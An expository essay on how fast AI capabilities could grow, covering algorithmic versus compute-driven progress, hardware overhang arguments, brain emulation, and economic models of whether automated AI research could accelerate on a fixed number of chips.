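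First they took a small transformer and swapped out its modern components one at a time. Most of these components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements since the LSTM reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9 in combination, compared with 21.7 when their separate effects were multiplied together. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they didn't test, the total reduction at this scale was less than a factor of 100.

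They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformers' error fell faster as compute grew, so their advantage widened. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which developers adopted after a 2022 paper known as Chinchilla, cut it by another factor of 3.7, also mostly at large scale. The other changes they counted gave a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total when measured in orders of magnitude.

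These results show why the contributions of compute and software are hard to separate. By the paper's estimate, the transformer, introduced in 2017, reduced the compute needed for that year's training runs by a factor of about 77, and for 2023's runs by a factor several times larger. This increase came from larger runs and required no new idea, though it looks like six years of steady algorithmic progress. But the same compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs, so, as in the min(*A*, *T*) example, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

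The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, an add-on that makes them about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary transformers.

This may also explain why the historical study missed the effect. Compute increased over the years, so a saving that grows with compute is very hard to distinguish from one that grows with time.

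However, the largest experiments used around 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the conclusions concern runs at least 10,000 times as large. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains.

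Two later papers add some support. The one on scaling exponents found that letting a model grow during training, or adding one simple component, gives savings that increase with scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1 to 2 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Standard tests showed several differences between architectures that are barely visible in runs of the size usual in universities. But the paper attributes this to small experiments being too insensitive to detect the differences, so some gains that seem to appear only at scale may also exist in smaller models.

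### Better data

The biggest gap in Gundlach and colleagues' work is that they ran no experiments on data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

In September 2026, Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by combining model designs and datasets from different years. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a recent open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole internet and uses a trained filter to pick text that makes models better. On a reading of the results that Patel and Han themselves call naive, better data accounts for most of the pretraining progress from 2019 to 2024, and model design for much less.

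This conflicts less with the work on scale than it seems to. Both the oldest and the newest designs in Patel and Han's comparison are transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch to the transformer, the one change in architecture that Gundlach and colleagues found to be worth a lot. They also found that later changes to the transformer brought little. The size of the gain from data is still in dispute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, though a factor of 10 has been claimed for one newer dataset.

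Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. This fits better data as an explanation more than scale-dependence, since the gains can't have come simply from using old inventions on larger runs. Part of the gain from data may still come from uncounted compute, because the total for a small model usually leaves out the compute used by the larger model that wrote its training text.

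### What past innovations cost to find

If algorithms need scale to be useful, they may also need scale to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of their time, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in the original papers.

Many algorithmic innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and nobody had to train a model to check them. About half took less compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model. But among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year,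 much faster than chips got cheaper.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, is less reassuring. It found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both findings can be true of the same invention. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, but the experiments behind it couldn't show how much compute it would save in a training run hundreds of times as large. A researcher with eight chips might have had to choose between the transformer and several other promising designs that later turned out to scale badly.

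Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret, so they are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Researchers may have needed less than that, because with fewer chips they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

### From past gains to forecasts

Compute and software have both contributed to past AI progress, and neither has clearly dominated. This record is much less useful for judging whether AI could speed up its own research on a fixed number of chips, because research staff and compute grew together. Tadepalli estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 23% a year, and the compute used for published experiments and for the largest training runs grew over the same years. If most software gains came from running the transformer at larger scale,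 they would have been smaller without new chips, however many researchers there were, but if they came from better data, a developer might have achieved more of them on the chips it already had.

The rates measure how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has it, so they also can't show whether hardware or a missing method will delay human-level AI. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the source of the 44-fold figure for image recognition, points out that the ideas that first make a capability possible can reduce the compute required by an astronomically larger factor. A trend of threefold or even 60-fold a year doesn't predict when someone will have the next such idea.

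## Why a late software breakthrough could make takeoff sudden

If the next big idea takes decades to arrive, chips will keep improving in the meantime. Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that this makes a late transition to human-level AI more sudden than an early one. They wrote before the era of very large neural networks, and one of their assumptions fits today's AI badly. Later arguments about *hardware overhang* (existing compute beyond what the first human-level system needs) have much the same structure.

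### The argument from 2010

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) begin from the older forecast that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI. In their version, an intelligence explosion follows by 2070. They describe an intelligence explosion as what happens once AI can replace people in almost every field, including AI research, and designs its own successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of the forecast's best-known defenders, claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better machines. He expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

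Sandberg found the hardware forecast pretty plausible. He found the explosion moderately plausible, because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because humans didn't evolve to be good at AI research. He was more doubtful that good hardware would lead to good software. Faster machines had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, and had made larger datasets usable. But in many fields the link was weak, and better software often brought larger improvements.

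Suppose hardware is the last ingredient. The software is ready before a big enough machine is, so the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest machine its builders can afford, with no capacity left for a second copy. Sandberg's example was a future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was then building. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same money pays for two copies after two years and 32 after ten.

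In the earlier example, hardware is ready in 2030 but the software arrives only in 2045. At the same rate of improvement, the money that would have paid for one copy of the AI in 2030 pays for about 180 in 2045. The builders can run all of them on the first day, or run fewer copies that are faster or larger. Fifteen years of hardware growth that would otherwise have followed the first human-level AI has already happened by the time it arrives.

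Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an early transition that at first goes no faster than Moore's law (the steady fall in the cost of computing), while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

It is hard for human-level AI to arrive late without a large hardware overhang, meaning much more computing power than the software needs, but this could happen in at least two ways. Chip progress might stall, or human-level AI might need far more compute than anyone expected, so that sufficient hardware would arrive late and be the last requirement met. Alternatively, the method people find in 2045 might need the computers of 2045. More compute lets researchers try cruder methods that use more of it, and one of those may succeed before anyone finds a more efficient method that would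 have run on a machine from 2030. The overhang would then be much smaller than the 15-year delay suggests.

Whether hardware or software comes last also affects how much warning people get. If hardware is last, forecasters can track the price of computing to see how close AI is, but they have no similar indicator for a software breakthrough. Sandberg expected most societies to be unprepared for a late software breakthrough, with little time to make the AI safe and strong first-mover advantages tempting developers to cut corners. Preparing would mean maintaining institutions for decades to deal with something most people thought unlikely. He also mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to.

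### Brain emulation

Sandberg suggested emulating human brains first as another way to avoid a late, sharp transition. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan, the economist Robin Hanson describes an emulation as an artificial system that takes over the brain's signal processing. Its builders need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the whole brain can think. Sandberg hoped that the pace of such a project would depend on hardware, and that more work on scanning and neuroscience could make it happen sooner.

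Whether hardware would set the pace depends on three technologies, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes. Builders have to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scans into a working model of its cells, and have computers powerful enough to run the model. Bostrom's point is that the order in which these arrive affects how much warning people get. The notes add that it might also matter a lot for society, a question that Hanson has discussed. The likely results are roughly these:

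| Last to arrive | Warning | Who benefits at first |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Long. People see emulations of small animals, then slow and very expensive human ones | Many groups, since scans and cell models are already common and nobody can afford many copies |
| Scanning | Some. Laboratories can measure how much brain tissue they scan each year | Whoever makes the first good scan, and the person in it, whom cheap computers can copy many times |
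| Cell modelling | Little. One insight can make old scans usable | Whoever has the insight, since the scans and cheap computers are waiting |

In the discussion below the notes, one commenter argues that emulation, unusually, could produce a sudden jump because its builders would be copying a finished design they hadn't developed. It is as if an advanced civilisation had locked up its nanotechnology nearby. Better lock-picking tools would yield no nanotechnology until the lock opened.

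Computing now looks unlikely to be the last of the three to be ready. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, supercomputers can already simulate simplified brains at the scale of a mammal's, while complete wiring maps have progressed only from a worm to an adult fruit fly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent memo, divides the remaining problem into scanning and modelling what the cells do, and doesn't list hardware as a separate challenge. This makes emulation a less promising way to get a gradual transition than it seemed in 2010. Sandberg had conceded that neuroscience might get stuck, which would give emulations their own hardware overhang.

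### How many copies a training cluster can run

An emulation doesn't need a long training run, because the scan supplies a finished mind. Today's AI does need one, and this weakens the idea that a hardware-limited arrival leaves no spare compute. Sandberg assumed that *running* the first human-level AI would take nearly all the hardware its builders had. With neural networks, training is the expensive part, and the training cluster is free once it ends:

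copies = training compute ÷ (training time in seconds × compute per copy per second)

Suppose a developer trains the first human-level AI with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP over 100 days. Over those 8.64 million seconds, the cluster performs about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. If one copy of the AI needs 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, the same cluster can run about 1.2 million copies the day after training ends, without any additional chips.

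10<sup>14</sup> matches Moravec's estimate for the human brain. A language model that used a trillion parameters for each token and produced 50 tokens a second would need about the same, at the usual two operations per parameter. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives an upper estimate of 10<sup>17</sup> for simulating the brain's neurons individually.

| FLOP per second for each copy | Copies on the cluster |
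|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.2 million |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 1,200 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 12 |

These are rough numbers. The number of copies could be lower, because chips running a model often have to wait for data from memory, or higher, because a developer usually has more chips than it uses for a final training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* also argues that soon after AI can do AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human ones today.

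The bottom row of the table is closer to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more compute per answer, so a developer might first reach human level with a system that uses 100,000 times as much compute on each problem as an ordinary model. The developer could then run only a dozen copies. If the cost of running them fell tenfold a year, it could run 120 a year later and 1,200 the year after, a much more gradual start.

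In the other rows, the developer has a large overhang for running models even though hardware came last, but it has none for training them. A million copies can start work at once, but a bigger model needs a bigger training run, and the developer has already done the biggest it could.

A 15-year wait for software would change both. With 180 times the compute, the developer could run about 210 million copies. It could also immediately use the new method in a training run 180 times as large, an increase of about 2.3 orders of magnitude. By Forethought's conversion, that is about three quarters of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with no new ideas or chips. Shulman and Sandberg's contrast therefore still holds, but the difference is in the size of the overhang.

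### Altman's case for starting early

If a late start makes takeoff sudden, starting soon may seem safer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations of early or late arrival and slow or fast takeoff. One of his reasons was that an earlier arrival would probably mean "less of a compute overhang". He also wrote that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation. OpenAI still expected a transition that began slowly to go quickly in its final stages.

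The argument for building AI sooner to reduce the chip overhang works if chips accumulate at the same rate whatever happens in AI. That was a fair assumption in 2010, when people bought most computers for other purposes, but it is a poor one now because better AI attracts investment, and developers spend much of it on chips. Suppose an early push brings human-level AI forward from 2032 to 2030, but also attracts so much investment that the world has as many chips in 2030 as it would otherwise have had in 2032. The overhang would be no smaller, and everyone would have two fewer years to prepare.

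*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* finds a conflict between Altman's argument and his plans for more chips. A commenter on the essay points to a different weakness in the argument. An earlier start would not necessarily make takeoff longer and therefore slower, because the end date isn't fixed. Work that brings the start forward can bring the end forward too, and extra chips may well shorten the time between them.

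### A new method that needs little compute

Steven Byrnes gives an extreme modern version of the software-last case in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never reach human-level generality, but that a method more like the brain's way of learning will. His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units and which nobody understands. Humans invented farming, science and computers using the same brain design.

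He guesses that this method would need about one gaming graphics card to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. Training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. The world would then already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. If each copy needed 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, a hundred clusters of the size in the earlier example could run over 100 million copies.

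Byrnes also expects very little research between the point where the method first looks relevant and superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. A team of 15 would finish in two years at most, which fits his estimate of zero to two years for the whole takeoff. He says that *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years instead. His estimate doesn't depend on AI improving itself, though he thinks self-improvement could shorten the period further.

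The number is so small because language models and brains learn differently. A language model gets most of its ability from imitating human text, which gives it a lot of knowledge early but makes it harder to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far past that level. Byrnes expects the same of brain-like AI, and he challenges those who disagree to name a bottleneck that would allow impressive early results but still hold back superintelligence for years.

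Compute is the most obvious constraint that could slow takeoff. Byrnes rules it out because he estimates that one graphics card would be enough, so much of the disagreement depends on that estimate. Suppose the developers need 30 full-scale training runs, one after another, to get the method right. If each run takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the example cluster needs more than eight years. If each takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, Forethought's estimate of what a human uses to learn, the same cluster can finish all 30 in three days, provided the work divides well among its chips. Byrnes allows a couple of weeks for a training run.

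Byrnes doesn't defend the number in that essay, and it rests largely on his views about what the brain computes. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made many years earlier, though he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin.

A better example comes from cryptography, in the discussion below *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. The designer of a cipher called Nimbus believed that an attacker would have to try all 2<sup>128</sup> keys, but someone broke it in about 2<sup>10</sup> steps. A single idea can therefore remove almost all the computation a problem requires. However, the attack came within a year of the cipher's publication, and the commenter who gave the example says that this rarely happens to ciphers that have been around for long. Researchers have studied the brain for decades, which counts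 against an easy discovery, though the cortex shows that they have still missed something.

### Whether scaling uses up the overhang

People who expect a smoother takeoff can reply that developers are now using up the overhang as it forms. When eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, someone with a good idea could multiply its compute many thousandfold just by spending more. Today's leading developers have increased their spending faster than chips have improved, and they already train on a large part of what they can buy, so they have less room for sudden growth. A new idea that made training ten times as efficient would give them one OOM at once, but then they would again have to wait for better hardware or find another idea.

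Having chips already busy with old software does little to smooth the transition, because a company can very quickly replace one model with another on the same machines. The transition is smoother if the old software is already good. If millions of chips are running AI that is almost at human level, replacing it with human-level AI is a much smaller step than if they are running something much weaker.

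The reply is therefore strong if the breakthrough is a modest improvement to present methods, but it does little to answer Byrnes's argument. If he is right, building data centres for language models uses up the overhang for those models while creating a larger one for whatever comes after them. This matters only if language models stall short of human-level ability, and Byrnes expects to find out quite soon whether they do.

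*Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* predicts mostly smooth progress because intelligence uses compute in predictable ways. One commenter on the post takes an intermediate view, expecting software alone to bring 1 to 3 OOMs before slow and expensive hardware changes block further progress. This commenter worries about a gain of about 2 OOMs in 6 to 12 months, which would be two to four times the recent growth rate of effective compute. Some of the more extreme stories involve more than 4 OOMs within days. Another commenter thinks the post proves too much, because the same reasoning would seem to rule out the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees.

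A hardware overhang gives a developer one large jump, but it doesn't by itself make progress keep accelerating. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, who both defended the idea of rapid self-improvement, did not adequately support their growth assumptions. Even if he is right, there could still be 210 million copies on the first day, because that number comes only from dividing the available compute by what each copy needs. The calculation doesn't show whether those copies could then improve AI much further on the same chips.

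## Whether automated research can accelerate without more chips

A large workforce of automated researchers doesn't guarantee that progress will keep speeding up. They might double the pace of research on their first day and then slow down, because they have used up the easy improvements or lack the chips to test harder ones. Economists have worked out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. In 2026, AI companies published much more data on how much of their research AI does.

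### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three ways for AI to improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and, with robots, building and running more chip factories. Each is a feedback loop, because better AI does the next round of work better, and each has a delay. New software usually requires a training run, though changes made after the main training take less time. New chip technology takes effect only after existing factories adopt it and print the chips, and extra chip production requires building new factories.

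| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | 50% | 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 6 OOMs |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 5 OOMs, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The odds rise to about 75% when the software and chip technology loops work together, and to about 90% when all three do.

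The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as raw materials last, and if the robots also improve, output more than doubles. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Doubling only the AI researchers would achieve less, since those inputs included more than thinking, but Forethought still expects more than one doubling. The evidence for acceleration in software is closer to borderline.

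A loop with long delays starts slowly even if it will certainly accelerate later. If each turn of a loop doubles effective compute, 16-fold growth takes one year with three-month turns and twelve years with three-year turns. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate, so an explosion cannot begin until AI and robots can build factories. Progress then starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and only later reaches doubling times of months or less. In the "rapid" scenario, software alone brings 6 orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips. The initial speed therefore depends mostly on the software loop.

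### Returns to software research

The strength of the software loop depends on its *returns*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. If AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do about twice as much research. Progress accelerates if this doubling of research input produces more than one further doubling of efficiency. If it produces less than one, progress slows even though the AI workforce is still growing.

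In the simplest model, twice as many researchers always work twice as fast, and

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

where *r* is the returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, whose estimate Forethought uses, put *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes three months, the rest would go like this:

| Returns | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (3 OOMs) |
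|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | Over 4,000 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | Under 8 months |

Progress more or less stops after a few doublings if returns are 0.4, but if they are 3.6, the tenth doubling would take about a day, far less than a training run. Developers could test some post-training changes that quickly, but Forethought expects the gains from these to diminish, and the length of a training run would then limit the speed of progress.

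Epoch AI's estimates of returns in several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. Davidson and Houlden's figure covers kinds of progress other than efficiency and counts only cognitive work as input. Its range extends well below 1, so a 50% chance that the software loop can accelerate without more chips seems reasonable. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed an ever-growing research effort. AI could be an exception because AI systems can serve as the extra researchers.

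But research staff and chips grew together in the years these estimates cover, so the returns may be lower if labour grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed.

### A ceiling on the pace

A sceptic would say that AI research is an experimental subject. Nobody can tell which ideas work without testing them, tests take compute, and past a certain point more researchers only make the queue for the chips longer. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. With equal weights, it is

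pace = (½ *K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ *L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *K* is compute for research and *L* is research labour. Both start at 1, so the pace also starts at 1. ρ (rho) measures how readily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 when ρ is negative.

Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. If labour rises to 100, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> falls to 0.40 and the pace rises to 6. At 100,000, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> falls to 0.10 and the pace rises to 20. As labour grows without limit, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> approaches 0, leaving only the ½ for compute in the brackets, and the pace approaches a ceiling of (½)<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. For any negative ρ, the ceiling is 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>.

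| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 316 | None |

The ceiling also depends on the weights, which nobody has measured well. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 if compute has a weight of 0.5, 2.4 if the weight is 0.7, and about 20 if it is 0.3.

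Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software explosion, in a passage quoted in Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). A 2014 study put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI said that bottlenecks this strong would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI got that figure, but he calculated from the same ρ that software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today.

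A rough calculation connects the two. Suppose software efficiency now doubles every six months, and unlimited AI labour makes research six times as fast. The first doubling then takes one month. Research effort can't rise further, but ideas keep getting harder to find, so with returns of 1.2, each doubling takes about 1.8 times as long as the one before. The next three take 1.8, 3.2 and 5.7 months. After almost a year, software is 16 times as efficient, compared with 4 times without the AI researchers, and progress is back to roughly its old pace. That gain is a little more than Epoch AI's figure but far from an explosion.

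### Estimates from four AI companies

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each observation covers one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

Computing got much cheaper over that decade compared with researchers' wages. A company that responds to such a change by using far more compute per employee can probably replace some labour with compute, while one that barely changes its mix probably needs the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate, the 2.58 mentioned earlier, means that when labour became twice as expensive relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee.

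In a second version, they accounted for the growth of AI models. An experiment that was large in 2016 may reveal little about a model from 2024, so they counted near-frontier experiments by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values have no meaning in the model, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

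To see what these numbers imply for an explosion, Whitfill and Wu assume that

rate of improvement = θ × *A*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*<sup>λ</sup>

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is research effort from compute and labour combined, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. With compute fixed and AI able to replace human researchers, the condition for explosive growth depends on the elasticity. The last column shows an example in which φ is 0.4, λ is 0.7, and the weight of compute, γ, is 0.5.

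| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, so it explodes |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.75, so it fades |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.4, so it fades |

When the elasticity is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and growth can become explosive only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused explosive growth.

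The data are too weak to choose between the estimates of 2.58 and zero. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that every company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, which is the quantity whose effect they wanted to measure. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they estimated many wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They also note that allowing for the size of training runs changed the first version's estimate, which suggests that version is wrong, because the estimate shouldn't have changed if raw compute were the right input.

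When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first version gave an elasticity of 0.89 instead of 2.58. The condition for an explosion is much stricter below 1, though they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar. In practice the difference may not matter much for a long time, because an elasticity of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace.

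### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks ρ is probably higher in AI research than in factories. One reason is that AI research depends on experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The formula treats the number of experiments as fixed, even though it grows as software improves.

Better software doesn't help if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because it makes the largest models more powerful by the same factor as the experiments. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

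But the leading companies may not have felt this scarcity if their share of the world's chips was growing. In 2024, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments and other development work as for final training runs, according to the estimate mentioned earlier.

Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods, such as the transformer, show their advantage only at large scale. And learning to use smaller experiments gives only a one-time increase in how many a company can run. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand times as many, but then the number stops growing. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller experiments.

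Davidson also argues that studies of factories measure the effect of more workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is already slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4, so the guess and the ceiling can't both be right. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but unlike the factory studies, they are about AI research.

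Davidson also objects that the formula is being extrapolated far beyond the economic data. In that data, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of 2, while in an explosion labour would grow by several orders of magnitude. This is an equally good reason to distrust a ceiling of 6 and a claim that there is no ceiling.

Over longer periods, economies behave as if ρ were close to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. He also argues that research has several routes to better AI, and that it is enough for one of them to avoid large experiments. But reorganising research may itself take experiments, and some of the routes that avoid large experiments offer limited gains. For example, a program that already uses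 its chips at 50% of their maximum speed can be made at most twice as fast.

Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Compute would then do little to slow the early part of an explosion but could stop it after a few OOMs. "Little" slightly understates the effect, since the formula gives a pace of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0 when labour has grown a thousandfold. He puts the chance of at least 5 OOMs in under a year without more hardware at 10–40%, and isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree much about the overall odds. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, but nobody has tested this.

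### Work that cannot be split up

More researchers might also fail to speed up research because some work has to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models leave this out. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many robots by duplicating its work, but a research team that duplicates another team's discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results.

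The λ in Whitfill and Wu's model covers part of this. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the research effort makes progress 10 times as fast, and a million times makes it 1,000 times as fast. More effort always speeds up progress in the model, though with diminishing returns. Trammell thinks progress has a maximum speed at any given time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again.

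The steps of a training run have to happen one after another. A developer with more chips can run more experiments at the same time, but it needs faster chips or some other advance to finish each one sooner. A project that needs four three-month experiments, each based on the result of the last, takes a year whether it has a thousand or a billion AI researchers.

Researchers also have to coordinate. Automated researchers should be much better at this than people, since they can share code and results without years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

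He uses the term *parallelization technology* for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the older models are right. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce grows, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

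Trammell still expects automated research to lead to an explosion of technology eventually, and he doesn't claim to know which case applies to AI. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, evidence that returns are above 1 isn't enough to predict an explosion. Knowing Whitfill and Wu's elasticity wouldn't be enough either, because even a developer with plenty of compute might have to wait for one experiment before designing the next.

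### How much research AI does now

Most of the evidence on this comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people in over 90% of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based these figures on its own records, including Slack messages.

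The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Anthropic has also reported that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If writing code used to take half of a project's time and is now eight times as fast, the whole project is only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

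OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that AI agents at the company are also completing more research tasks on their own. By OpenAI's own estimate, their success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them.

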